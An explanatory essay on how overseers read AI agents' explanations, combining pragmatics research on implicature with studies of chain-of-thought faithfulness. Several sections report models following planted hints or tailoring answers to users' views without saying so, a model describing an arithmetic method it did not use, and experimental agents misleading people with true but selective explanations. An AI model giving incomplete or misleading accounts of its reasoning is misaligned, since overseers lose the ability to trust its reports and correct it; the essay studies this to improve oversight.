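Here $\propto$ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities of all possible utterances must be scaled to add up to 1. $U_{\text{rel}}$ measures how useful the utterance is for the listener's next action, and $U_{\text{acc}}$ measures how accurate it is. Because both switches had contributed, only "equally good" counted as fully accurate. The weight $\lambda$ runs from 0 (only accuracy matters) to 1 (only usefulness matters), and $\beta$ sets how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The best fit had $\lambda = 0.84$ and $\beta = 3.51$. The model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.81, compared with 0.61 for a version with usefulness alone and 0.47 for one with accuracy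 alone.

So whether speakers name an abnormal or a normal cause may depend largely on what they expect listeners to do. These speakers knew exactly what the listener could do next, which is rarely true outside a game. They also had to choose from three fixed answers, so they could not name both switches and say which one to adjust.

Other explainers look further ahead than the next action. In *Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 100 people read about Alice leading her friend Bob through a small town to buy a snack. Bob asks why they are going that way. Participants chose which of four facts Alice should mention, such as that she needs cash or that the main street is closed. They often chose facts that would prevent confusion later in the walk, as well as facts that answered his question.

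They also rarely chose facts that Bob probably knew already. In one model, Alice works out what Bob misunderstands, corrects it and avoids telling him what he already knows. This model explained 88% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 51% without the penalty for repeating known facts. This fits Hilton's account, in which speakers may omit a cause that seems too obvious to mention.

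An agent that chose causes in these ways would have good reasons to mention the backup. The operator can make a new one in minutes, but might need a manager's permission to lift the freeze, and probably knows about the freeze anyway. The answer would be useful advice about what to do first, but the operator would be mistaken to conclude from it that the backup affected the agent's decision more than the freeze did.

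### A formal model of speakers and listeners

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), by Jacqueline Harding, Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard, combines these ideas in a rational speech act model. Such models express Grice's reasoning in probabilities. In them, a simple listener takes words literally, a speaker chooses words with that listener in mind, and a more sophisticated listener reasons about the speaker's choice.

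The listener knows that something happened and has asked why. Several possible worlds are compatible with what the listener knows. Each world $w$ consists of a causal model of what depends on what, and the background facts that determine which events occurred. $\text{Prior}(w)$ is the probability the listener assigns to $w$ before hearing an answer. A message $m$, such as "because the backup was old", is true in $w$ if the cause it names contributed to the outcome in $w$.

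The literal listener, $L0$, rules out the worlds where the message is false and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest:

$$P_{L0}(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \cdot \mathbf{1}[m \text{ is true in } w].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\ldots]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The listener then chooses an action $a$, where $R(a, w)$ is the reward for taking that action in world $w$:

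$$\pi_{L0}(a \mid m) \propto \exp\Big(\beta_L \sum_w P_{L0}(w \mid m)\, R(a, w)\Big).$$

$\pi_{L0}(a \mid m)$ is the probability that the listener chooses $a$ after hearing $m$. The number $\beta_L$ measures how reliably the listener picks the action with the highest expected reward. At 0 the choice is random, and as $\beta_L$ grows without limit, the probability of picking the best action approaches 1.

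The speaker, $S$, knows which world is actual and can work out how useful each message would be to the literal listener:

$$U_S(m, w) = \sum_a \pi_{L0}(a \mid m)\, R(a, w).$$

Messages also have a cost, written $\text{Cost}(m)$, because long or obscure answers take effort to produce and understand. The speaker weighs usefulness against cost, with $\beta_S$ measuring how reliably the speaker picks the best message:

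$$P_S(m \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta_S\,[U_S(m, w) - \text{Cost}(m)]\big).$$

Finally, the pragmatic listener, $L$, asks how likely the speaker would have been to choose this message in each world:

$$P_L(w \mid m) \propto \text{Prior}(w) \cdot P_S(m \mid w).$$

This is the same step as the earlier calculation, with $P_S$ in place of the measured rates of 0.89 and 0.32.

When the speaker does not know what the listener plans to do, the model assumes a general-purpose task in which the listener picks one factor to control, and the choice is scored by the probability that changing that factor would change the outcome. For two independent causes with probabilities of 20% and 80%, the scores are the same as the numbers in the table about controlling the balls. The model therefore predicts that speakers will name the abnormal cause when both causes are necessary and the normal one when either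 is sufficient, even though this preference is not built into it.

### When one reason sounds like the only reason

The model also accounts for the exhaustive reading, in which a listener takes the reason given to be the only one that mattered. In one of the paper's examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday the week before and wonders whether that is part of the reason. He asks Alice, who says, "because you were late". Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, so he learns nothing from the literal answer. But Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so he can conclude that it did not.

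The same reasoning applies to the migration, and it can go wrong. Suppose the operator thinks three situations are equally likely: only an old backup stopped the migration, only a freeze did, or both were present and either alone would have stopped it. The operator can make a fresh backup, lift the freeze, or do both. The rewards below come from the paper's example about which roommates drank someone's milk.

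| Operator's action | Only the backup | Only the freeze | Either would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a fresh backup | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lift the freeze | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Do both | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This calculation assumes that the operator and the agent always choose the best option and pick at random when options tie. If the agent names only the backup, a literal listener rules out "only the freeze" and gives the other two situations a probability of 0.5 each. Making a fresh backup and doing both then look equally good to the operator, who can expect a reward of 0.5 in either situation. If either factor would have stopped the migration and the agent names both, the operator does both and gets 1.

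If extra words cost nothing, an agent in that last situation will always name both factors. A pragmatic listener who hears only about the backup can then be certain that nothing else mattered. But if naming the second factor costs more than the 0.5 it would gain, the agent will name just one of them, chosen at random. A listener who knows this should give "only the backup" a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

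The exhaustive reading, that the agent had no other reason, is then still reasonable but no longer certain. An operator who tells the agent to answer in one short sentence makes it harder for the agent to mention a second reason, and so should conclude less from its absence.

The paper measures how good an explanation is by how much it changes the listener's reward, compared with no explanation. Without one, the operator would make a fresh backup and lift the freeze, since doing both has the highest average reward across the three situations. If only the backup mattered, an explanation that names it raises the reward from 0 to 1. If either factor alone would have stopped the migration, the same explanation is still true but lowers the reward from 1 to 0, because the operator makes a fresh backup and leaves the freeze in place. The numbers are arbitrary, but they illustrate how a true explanation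 can leave an overseer worse off than no explanation.

### From "if" to "only if"

People make a similar inference from sentences with "if". Most people take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" to mean that you will get the money only if you mow. In classical logic, however, "if $p$, then $q$" is false only when $p$ is true and $q$ is false, so the sentence would still be true if you cooked dinner instead and got the $50 for that. Many linguists explain the inference as another exhaustive reading, in which the listener assumes that the speaker has named every condition that would lead to payment.

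The agent's answer suggests a rule that if the backup is more than a day old, the agent skips the migration. Taken literally, this rule leaves open what the agent does when the backup is fresh. But the operator may read "if" as "only if", which implies that the agent will run the migration once there is a fresh backup. This is another way the operator could come to believe that a fresh backup would have been enough.

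In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) compared how 313 people and 25 language models read such sentences in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In a typical item, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". The question is whether, based on what Mary said, Paul got the money. The researchers counted "no" as the "only if" reading, and people answered "no" more than 88% of the time. Evcen and Barner had earlier found a rate of about 82% in English.

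People do not read every "if" as "only if". The researchers also used sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", where John's hunger has no effect on the pizza. When told that John was not hungry, people still said 57% of the time that there was pizza. An agent might similarly tell an operator, "If you need it sooner, there is a backup from this morning in storage", when the backup is there whether or not the operator is in a hurry.

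Most of the models applied one rule to both kinds of sentence. Twelve, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stayed close to the logical definition of "if". Eight, including Llama 3.3 and Grok 4 Fast, read "if" as "if and only if", even in the pizza sentences. The remaining five gave mixed results or performed poorly. Neither a model's architecture nor whether it was built for reasoning predicted how well it matched the expected human readings.

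This comparison has several limitations. A "no" could mean that Paul did not get the money, or only that Mary's words don't establish that he did. The researchers sorted people's answers into true, false and undetermined, but models' answers only into true and false, so a cautious "we can't tell" is hard to compare. They tested the models in October and November 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The test also measured how models read conditionals, not whether they anticipate how people will read the models' explanations.

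The result matters more directly when the overseer is also a model. Suppose a second model decides whether to retry the migration after someone has made a fresh backup. If it reads the agent's rule as "only if", it will expect the migration to run and approve the retry. If it follows the logical definition, it will leave open whether the migration will run and may check for other obstacles first. If a freeze were still in place, this literal reading would lead to better oversight, even though it is less like a person's.

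## When listeners assume a cooperative and informed speaker

The speaker in the formal model knew what had happened and wanted the listener to act well on it. Bob could rule out the forgotten birthday only because Alice knew why Charlie was cross and would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered. If Alice had been guessing, or had wanted Bob to stay in trouble, he could have learned nothing about the birthday from "because you were late". An operator who hears only about the backup also assumes that the agent knows what happened and wants to help, usually without noticing.

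### Three conditions for treating an omission as a denial

Most theories since Grice agree on three conditions for inferring something from what a speaker leaves out, as Porrini, Surian and Pouscoulous (2025) explain in *How speaker cooperation and knowledge prime scalar implicatures*. The speaker must be cooperative and know the relevant facts, and the omitted point must be relevant to the conversation. If someone says that John ate some of the cookies, we infer that he did not eat them all, because a helpful speaker who knew he had eaten them all would have said so.

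The knowledge condition is the easiest to overlook. Evcen, Bale and Barner, in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*, show where the argument relies on it. Let $q$ be the claim that a freeze also stopped the migration, and let $K(q)$ mean that the agent knows $q$. The symbol $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or".

1. A cooperative agent that knew $q$ would have mentioned it, because $q$ is relevant. It did not, so $\neg K(q)$.
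2. The agent knows whether $q$ is true: $K(q) \lor K(\neg q)$.
3. Therefore $K(\neg q)$, and since nobody can know a falsehood, $q$ is false.

Without step 2, the argument shows only that the agent does not know that the freeze mattered. That would also be true of an agent that had no idea why it stopped.

| Condition that fails | What the operator may conclude from silence about the freeze | How this could happen |
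|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Nothing, since the agent may know about the freeze and leave it out | Training rewarded short, reassuring answers |
| Knowledge | Only that the agent does not know that the freeze mattered | The agent no longer has any record of what it checked |
| Relevance | Nothing, since the agent had no reason to bring it up | The operator asked only whether the backup had been a problem |

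Porrini and colleagues give a case where the difference between "some" and "all" isn't relevant. John feels ill, everyone knows that he is severely allergic to peanuts, and the cookies contained peanuts. "John ate some of the cookies" explains his illness whether or not he finished them, so the listener has no reason to infer that he left any.

The operator should respond differently to each failure. If the agent left out the freeze because it seemed irrelevant, asking "Did anything else stop you?" will probably bring it up. If the agent doesn't know, the same question may only produce a guess. If the agent isn't cooperating, the operator needs evidence other than its answers.

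In practice the conditions hold to some degree, and a short calculation shows how quickly small doubts add up. Let $p$ be the probability, before the agent answers, that the freeze also mattered. If it did matter, let $k$ be the probability that the agent knows this, $v$ the probability that it then considers the freeze relevant, and $c$ the probability that it is then willing to mention it. The agent therefore mentions a freeze that mattered with probability $r = kvc$. If it never invents a freeze, then after an answer that leaves the freeze out,

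$$P(\text{freeze mattered} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{p(1-r)}{1-pr}.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5. If all three conditions are certain to hold, $r$ is 1 and the probability falls to 0, which is the full exhaustive reading. If each has a probability of 0.8, $r$ is about 0.51 and the probability falls only to about 0.33. If the agent is perfectly helpful but has a 20% chance of knowing that the freeze mattered, the probability is still 0.44. These numbers are invented, but they show that a cooperative agent with poor knowledge of its own reasons gives the operator little reason to rule anything out.

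### Speakers who know only part of the facts

Listeners take a speaker's knowledge into account. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013) found that the inference from "some" to "not all" weakens when the speaker has seen only part of the evidence. For example, a technician responsible for three backups might report that some are corrupt. If the technician has checked all three, we can infer that at least one is fine. If the technician has checked only two and found both corrupt, they can't yet say "all", and the third may be corrupt too.

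Readers seem to make this adjustment as they read. In an experiment by Bergen and Grodner, which Evcen and colleagues describe, a narrator who had either "meticulously compiled" or merely "skimmed" an investment report said that some of the property investments had lost money. The next sentence began with "The rest". People read those words faster when the narrator had compiled the report, apparently because they had already inferred that some investments had not lost money.

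Evcen and colleagues tested whether the same is true of reading "if" as "only if". In one experiment, people were more likely to take the stated condition as the only one when the speaker knew about all the alternatives than when the speaker knew about only some. The operator's situation is similar. Unless the agent knows what else would make it skip the migration, "If the backup is old, I skip the migration" doesn't suggest that a fresh backup would be enough.

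They also varied the question. Participants watched videos in which Mary, wearing headphones, pressed three buttons and heard an animal sound from each. Someone then asked her a question, and she always answered that if you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking. Participants were more likely to infer that only the blue button barked when she was asked which button would play a dog sound than when she was asked what the blue button would do. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether the question matters, and Cariani and Rips had found no effect in seven experiments. If the effect is real, an operator who asks "Was the backup a problem?" and hears "yes" has less reason to infer that it was the only problem than one who asks "What stopped you?" and hears only about the backup.

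### Uncooperative speakers

Grice's theory explains implicatures by assuming cooperation, so one might expect them to disappear when the speaker is an opponent. Dan Sperber and colleagues propose instead that listeners still work out what an opponent is implying, then decide whether to believe it.

Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, in *Quantity implicatures in a competitive game*, tested these predictions with 140 people. In each round, a participant saw two cards and a description of the winning one, supposedly written by another player. The other player was a partner, an opponent, or an opponent who was not allowed to lie. In the important rounds, the description was literally true of both cards, but its implicature fitted only one. For example, "Most of the objects are lamps" is literally true of a card showing only lamps, but it suggests that the card also shows something else.

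Participants picked the implied card less often when the speaker was an opponent than when the speaker was a partner. When the opponent could lie, they picked it no more often than chance. When the opponent had to tell the truth, they still favoured the implied card, though less strongly than they favoured a card that alone fit the description literally. Dulcinati and Pouscoulous suggest that people partly extend a ban on lying to what a speaker implies, although the rules of the game did not. An overseer who believes that a model never states falsehoods could make the same mistake by trusting what the model implies.

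In Pouscoulous and Dulcinati's *Scalar implicatures in non-cooperative contexts*, 425 people answered separate questions about what a speaker meant and what was true, because choosing a card cannot show whether someone missed the implicature or noticed it and suspected a trick. In one story, you are about to take an exam at work and ask a colleague who has just taken it whether you must answer all the open questions. The colleague replies that you must answer some of them. In the cooperative version, everyone gets a bonus if enough people pass. In the other version, only one person can pass.

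Participants were about equally likely in both versions to think the colleague meant "not all". But those who read about the competitive exam were more likely to think they might have to answer all the questions anyway, and that the colleague was trying to mislead them. They understood the implicature but discounted it, which supports Sperber's view, at least when the speaker's motive is as obvious as it was in these stories.

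Speakers seem to count on being understood in this way. In *Strategies of Deception*, Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019) had 103 people describe cards to a simulated player they believed was real. Some had to help this player find the green-bordered card, while others won if the player chose the red one. The player supposedly knew which game it was. A describer could mislead with a statement true of both cards, such as "some of the objects are keys", if its implicature pointed to the wrong one.

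Describers who had learned in training how the other player responded most often made the choice that would win. When the other player took descriptions at face value, winning meant misleading that player. However, only 38 of the 64 people in the competitive games learned how the other player responded, and the main analysis left out the rest. Franke and colleagues conclude that speakers expect listeners to draw implicatures even from what a known opponent says. This is puzzling if everyone is fully rational, because a listener who knew the speaker's aim would not be misled. One explanation they discuss is that people reason only a step or two ahead about what others are thinking.

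Anne Reboul has suggested that people scrutinise a conclusion less when they have drawn it themselves. If she is right, the operator may examine the agent's claim about the backup more carefully than the operator's own inference that nothing else mattered.

### Do people extend these assumptions to machines?

The experiments with opponents made the speaker's motives hard to ignore. Porrini and colleagues asked whether a speaker matters even when the task doesn't require thinking about one. Their participants read a description such as "some of the symbols are stars", then chose between a visible card and a covered one. If every symbol on the visible card was a star, choosing the covered card meant they had drawn the implicature. Half the participants thought the descriptions were written by other players who had seen both cards and wanted to help. The rest saw descriptions appear on the screen.

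The study included 195 people in its first experiment and 110 in its second. People drew implicatures even from text with no apparent author, but the odds were roughly twice as high when they believed a helpful author had written it. The imaginary players were both helpful and well informed, so the experiments cannot separate the effects of cooperation and knowledge.

A chatbot could fall anywhere between these two cases. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, told 40 people that ChatGPT had written the messages in a simple game. A participant might see a red square, a red circle and a third object, along with the message "red". The sender could use only four messages: "red", "green", "circle" and "triangle". A sender who meant the red circle could have sent the unambiguous message "circle", but there was no message for "square", so "red" suggests the red square.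 Participants divided 100 points among the objects according to how likely they thought ChatGPT was to have meant each one.

The table compares their answers with those of people in an earlier study who believed the sender was an adult or a four-year-old child.

| Supposed sender | Average points for the implied object | People who explained the inference correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 |
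| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 |
| Four-year-old child | 56.8 | 6 of 40 |

Someone who took the message literally would give the square and the circle 50 points each. On average, then, people favoured the implied object about half as strongly when the sender was ChatGPT as when it was an adult. Yet when the researchers later explained the reasoning and asked how likely it was that ChatGPT could reason that way, the average rating was 4.05 out of 5, and many who gave the top rating had just taken its messages literally.

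Mayn and colleagues offer two explanations. Some participants may not have seen the inference themselves until the questionnaire explained it. Others may have thought ChatGPT could choose the most helpful message but doubted that it would. Mayn and colleagues cite work by Peña and colleagues, in which people initially took a computer partner's viewpoint into account less than a human partner's. The difference disappeared when the researchers presented the computer as a collaborator with a shared goal.

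This makes it risky to apply the ChatGPT result directly to overseers. An operator who asks a question gets a reply addressed to them, from a system that its makers present as an assistant, which could make cooperation easier to assume than in a game with one-word messages. The study's cover story referred to an early chatbot, ChatGPT 3.5, and most participants had little experience with it. People who work with agents every day may have quite different expectations. The comparison groups also came from a separate study, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the three senders.

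Later work by the same group helps explain the result but does not replicate it with a newer chatbot. In *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, Mayn (2026) includes the ChatGPT experiment and suggests that people may reason less deeply about artificial speakers because they are less sure that such speakers are cooperative. In a related experiment, reported in *People do not engage in ad-hoc reasoning about alternative messages*, Mayn, Duff and colleagues used a sender with no intentions, telling participants that a simple program picked any true message at random.

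Even a random sender's message carries some information about what it left out. Suppose the program sends "green", which fits both a green square and a green triangle. It has only one possible message for the square, but for the triangle it would choose between "green" and "triangle". If both objects were equally likely beforehand,

$$P(\text{square} \mid \text{green}) = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

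Almost nobody reasoned this way. Of the 79 people in the analysis, at least 65% in each group split their points evenly, and only one gave answers close to two-thirds in the first half of the experiment. Practice in listing every message that fitted each object did not help. Despite the instructions, a few people expected the program to choose sensibly.

This is the same two-thirds as for the agent that picks one of its two reasons at random to save words. An operator who sees such an agent as a colleague may be certain that the reason it gives is its only one, while one who sees it as a random program may ignore the evidence.

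### Can a language model implicate anything?

Some philosophers would say that the agent never implied anything about the freeze. For Grice, meaning something involves intending to produce a belief in the audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, recalls Grice's example of someone who leaves B's handkerchief at a murder scene so that a detective will suspect B. The detective may come to believe that B is guilty, but the handkerchief does not mean this, because the plan does not depend on the detective recognising the intention behind it.

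Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, spells out the problem for implicature. Suppose someone asks what you thought of a long film, and you reply that you were delighted when the credits started rolling. On Grice's account, you implicate that you did not enjoy it only if three things are true:

- Your listener presumes that you are being cooperative.
- Making sense of your reply as a cooperative one requires the listener to suppose that you believe you did not enjoy the film.
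- You think that the listener can work this out.

Connolly argues that the way chatbots are built gives us no good reason to think they have beliefs or intentions. If they have none, they cannot meet these conditions, and people cannot implicate anything to them either, since a listener without beliefs cannot presume or suppose anything. Yet when Connolly made the remark about the credits to a chatbot, the chatbot responded appropriately to the negative opinion.

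Connolly considers several possible solutions without settling on one, including that chatbots may have states that do the same job as beliefs, or that communication may require less than Grice thought. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argue that a machine could perform some speech acts by having objectives, which need not involve consciousness or a belief that success is possible.

Fintan Mallory argues that a chatbot's words have no meaning of their own and that users knowingly respond as if they did, much as people go along with a game of make-believe. This explains how a conversation can seem to make sense when only the user means anything by their words. The account fits oversight less well, because the operator who makes a fresh backup and approves another attempt believes, rather than pretends, that the agent gave a reason. If that belief is wrong, the database is at risk.

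Piwek finds it "somewhat too convenient" to rule out chatbots as speakers on the grounds that they lack intentions. Fine-tuning arguably gives them implicit goals, such as following instructions, and prompts can add others. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom's work, Piwek prefers to test whether a system can take part in giving and asking for reasons. A speaker who makes a claim commits to not contradicting it and may have to justify it. Piwek challenged two 2024 chatbots on the product of two large numbers. Gemini always conceded, even when the user was clearly wrong, and ChatGPT-4o offered to recompute after every challenge. Piwek thought neither behaved like a speaker who cared about its contribution.

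Those systems are now old, but an operator can still use the test by suggesting a different cause. If an agent says the backup stopped it, then readily agrees when the operator suggests it was the network, neither answer deserves much confidence.

An overseer can decide what to infer without settling the dispute. The calculation about the freeze needs only the probability that the agent would have mentioned it if it had mattered, and developers could estimate that by testing the agent in cases where they know the causes. The higher that probability, the better evidence the agent's silence is that the freeze did not matter, whether or not the agent has beliefs or good intentions. Intentions matter more for other questions, such as whether an agent that misleads someone has deceived them.

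*How do we understand machines that talk to us?*, a 2023 research proposal from the University of Oslo, describes planned eye-tracking and picture-selection experiments to test whether people attribute implicatures to language models or interpret them more literally than they interpret human speakers.

### True explanations that mislead

A machine's explanation can mislead people without containing any false statements. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 people maps with several routes and their travel times. Participants chose a route, saw an AI agent recommend one, and chose again. The recommended route was typically longer, and nothing in the explanation really justified it. The researchers designed the agents around findings about what people like in explanations, including those in Miller's survey.

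| Agent | Style of explanation | How often people changed their choice | Participants who chose to install it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Long, general discussion of topics such as topography and traffic signals | Over 43% | 40% |
| Contrastive | Comparison with worse routes only | Over 43% | 38% |
| Statistical | General formulas for travel time | 15% | 6% |
| Sociable | Flattery about the participant's taste | 18% | 4% |

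Of the 50 participants, 44 changed their minds at least once. The Exhaustive agent is the most relevant here because Masters and colleagues describe it as entirely truthful, yet it gave people a lot of information that had no particular bearing on the recommended route. A listener who assumes that a speaker is being relevant would take a discussion of traffic signals to mean that the signals favour that route. But Masters and colleagues did not ask participants what they had inferred, so some may just have been impressed by the length of the explanation or tired of reading it.

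The Contrastive agent exploited its choice of which alternatives to compare. It could recommend a 25-minute route and correctly say that it is faster than routes of 30 and 35 minutes, while leaving out a 20-minute route. A database agent could similarly explain why skipping the migration was safer than running it, without mentioning that a fresh backup would have been safer still and let the work go ahead.

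Masters and colleagues also tested an agent that gave an equally bad recommendation with no explicit explanation. It showed the routes in a standard table, ranked by speed, and people changed their choice only 10.7% of the time. Because the layout also differed, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from omitting the explanation.

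## What models leave out when they explain themselves

Overseers usually assume that an agent knows its own reasons. Researchers have tested this assumption on many models by planting an influence, so that they know one real reason before reading the explanation.

### How researchers measure faithfulness

In most tests, researchers add one detail to an input, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation mentions the detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit, a model answers "to be helpful". The researchers then insert one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late. If the model now answers "to take credit", the new word changed the answer, and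 a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

There are four possible results.

| | Explanation mentions the detail | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Detail changed the answer | Faithful | Omission |
| Detail did not change the answer | False reason | Faithful |

Some earlier tests counted only the first row, so a model that mentioned every detail would have scored perfectly. Cheah and colleagues instead use the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether a detail changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation is 1 if the explanations mention exactly those details that changed an answer, and 0 if they mention those details just as often as the others.

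This method can miss real causes. Suppose the old backup and the freeze would each have stopped the migration alone. Adding or lifting the freeze then doesn't change what the agent does, so the test would count the freeze as having no influence and score an answer that left it out as faithful. It would not catch the operator's mistaken belief that only the old backup mattered.

### Hints that models follow but do not mention

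The best-known results come from a 2025 test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion or metadata that gave an answer away. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning trace mentioned it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Some models learned to exploit hints more often through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. These models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

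Both models are old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are rough because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared visible answers with traces in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, to see how much an overseer would miss by reading only the answer.

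| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The traces mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases and the answers in about 33%. Young searched for keywords such as "professor" and "pattern", so a match does not prove that the model admitted following the hint. The models were also not asked why they gave their answers. A model answering a chemistry question may have no reason to bring up the professor, and might disclose more if asked.

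Overseers often have to rely on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models. Even a raw trace is not a recording of the model's computation. The same essay describes a 2025 finding from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University that replacing correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones did not make a model worse at a formal reasoning task.

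Agents get much of their information from tools rather than from the user's message, and this seems to make omissions more common. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Their questions, on matters such as a county vote on resettling refugees, came with evidence of the user's existing view, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The evidence either stated that view outright or required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

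When an answer matched the user's view, the researchers checked whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that view. Traces recorded this less often when the evidence of the view came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points depending on the model, and also less often when the model had to infer the view. Some answers would have matched by chance, so the absolute rates are hard to interpret, but the direction was the same in all 15 models.

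Asking models to disclose more did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute all relevant information to its source and say how each source had shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unreported tailoring to user messages became more common.

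### What silence shows

These rates can go into the earlier formula for what the agent's silence shows, where $r$ is the probability that it mentions a real influence. If there was an even chance beforehand that the freeze mattered, and the agent never mentions a factor without influence, the formula simplifies to

$$P(\text{freeze mattered} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{1-r}{2-r}.$$

If the agent mentions real influences 90% of the time, its silence lowers the probability that the freeze mattered from 50% to about 9%. At 25%, the probability falls only to about 43%, so the operator learns very little. The table shows the results of the same formula for the measured rates.

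| Type of text | Rate of mentioning the hint | Probability that an unmentioned factor mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Traces of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 9% |
| Traces of DeepSeek-R1 in Anthropic's test | 39% | 38% |
| Visible answers of 12 open-weight models | 33% | 40% |
| Traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 43% |

The belief that *nothing* else mattered is harder to justify, because it covers every factor the agent left out. Suppose there are three such factors, each with an independent 50% chance of having mattered. Before the agent answers, the probability that none of them mattered is 12.5%. After it answers without mentioning any of them, that probability is about 75% if the agent mentions real influences 90% of the time, but only about 19% if it mentions them 25% of the time.

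The assumption that the agent never cites a false reason is too generous. If it mentions a factor without influence with probability $f$, the result becomes

$$P(\text{freeze mattered} \mid \text{not mentioned}) = \frac{1-r}{(1-r)+(1-f)}.$$

When $r$ and $f$ are equal, the agent's silence leaves the probability at 50%. If an agent mentioned 80% of real influences and 20% of irrelevant factors, the correlation between influence and mention would be 0.6. There would still be a 20% chance that the freeze mattered if the agent didn't mention it, and a 20% chance that it played no part if the agent did.

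A model may also acknowledge some influences far more often than others. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. At those rates, silence would be good evidence against a harmful hint but almost no evidence against a helpful one. To learn what an agent's silence about freezes means, a developer would therefore have to test the agent with freezes, not with professors.

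### How Claude said it added 36 and 59

An explanation can also describe a process that never took place. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) examines the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. One of its examples, which Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises, is how the model adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps.

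The model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum while the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, in which you add the 6 and the 9, write the 5 and carry the 1.

That is a valid way to show that the answer is 95, but it isn't how the model reached it. Anthropic suggests that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but must learn to do it "in their heads" without such guidance. The two skills can therefore develop separately.

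Changing the input would not easily have exposed this error. If the question had been 36 plus 58, both methods would have given 94, and the model could have given the same explanation about carrying the 1. The researchers found the mismatch by looking inside the model. This took a few hours of work even for prompts of a few dozen words, and it captured only a fraction of the computation.

### Asking what would have changed the answer

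The operator might avoid some of these problems by asking the agent what would have had to be different for it to run the migration. If the agent can predict its own behaviour, this directly tests the belief that a fresh backup would have been enough.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models a similar question in three tasks, which concerned income, house prices and heart disease. In the income task, a model guessed from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. There were only 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers could collect the model's guess for every one and find the smallest change in age or education that would reverse a guess. They then asked the model to propose a change that would reverse its guess, and tested the proposal in a fresh conversation.

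When the researchers asked for any change that would work, the proposals nearly always succeeded but were much larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but when it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed changes that were too small. In the income task, the share of successful proposals fell from 97% to 36%. On average across all tasks, the models found the smallest change 3% of the time when asked for any change and 15% of the time when asked for the smallest.

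Random variation in the models' guesses explains little of this. The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3, and 91.4% of the model's failed proposals failed under every wording.

Suppose the migration agent accepts any backup less than 24 hours old, and this one was 40 hours old. If the agent made the same kinds of mistake, it might tell the operator that it needed a backup from the last five minutes, which would work but lead to a wasteful backup schedule. If the operator pressed it for the smallest change that would have worked, it might say that a 36-hour-old backup would have been fine. The operator would then approve a second attempt, and the agent would skip it again.

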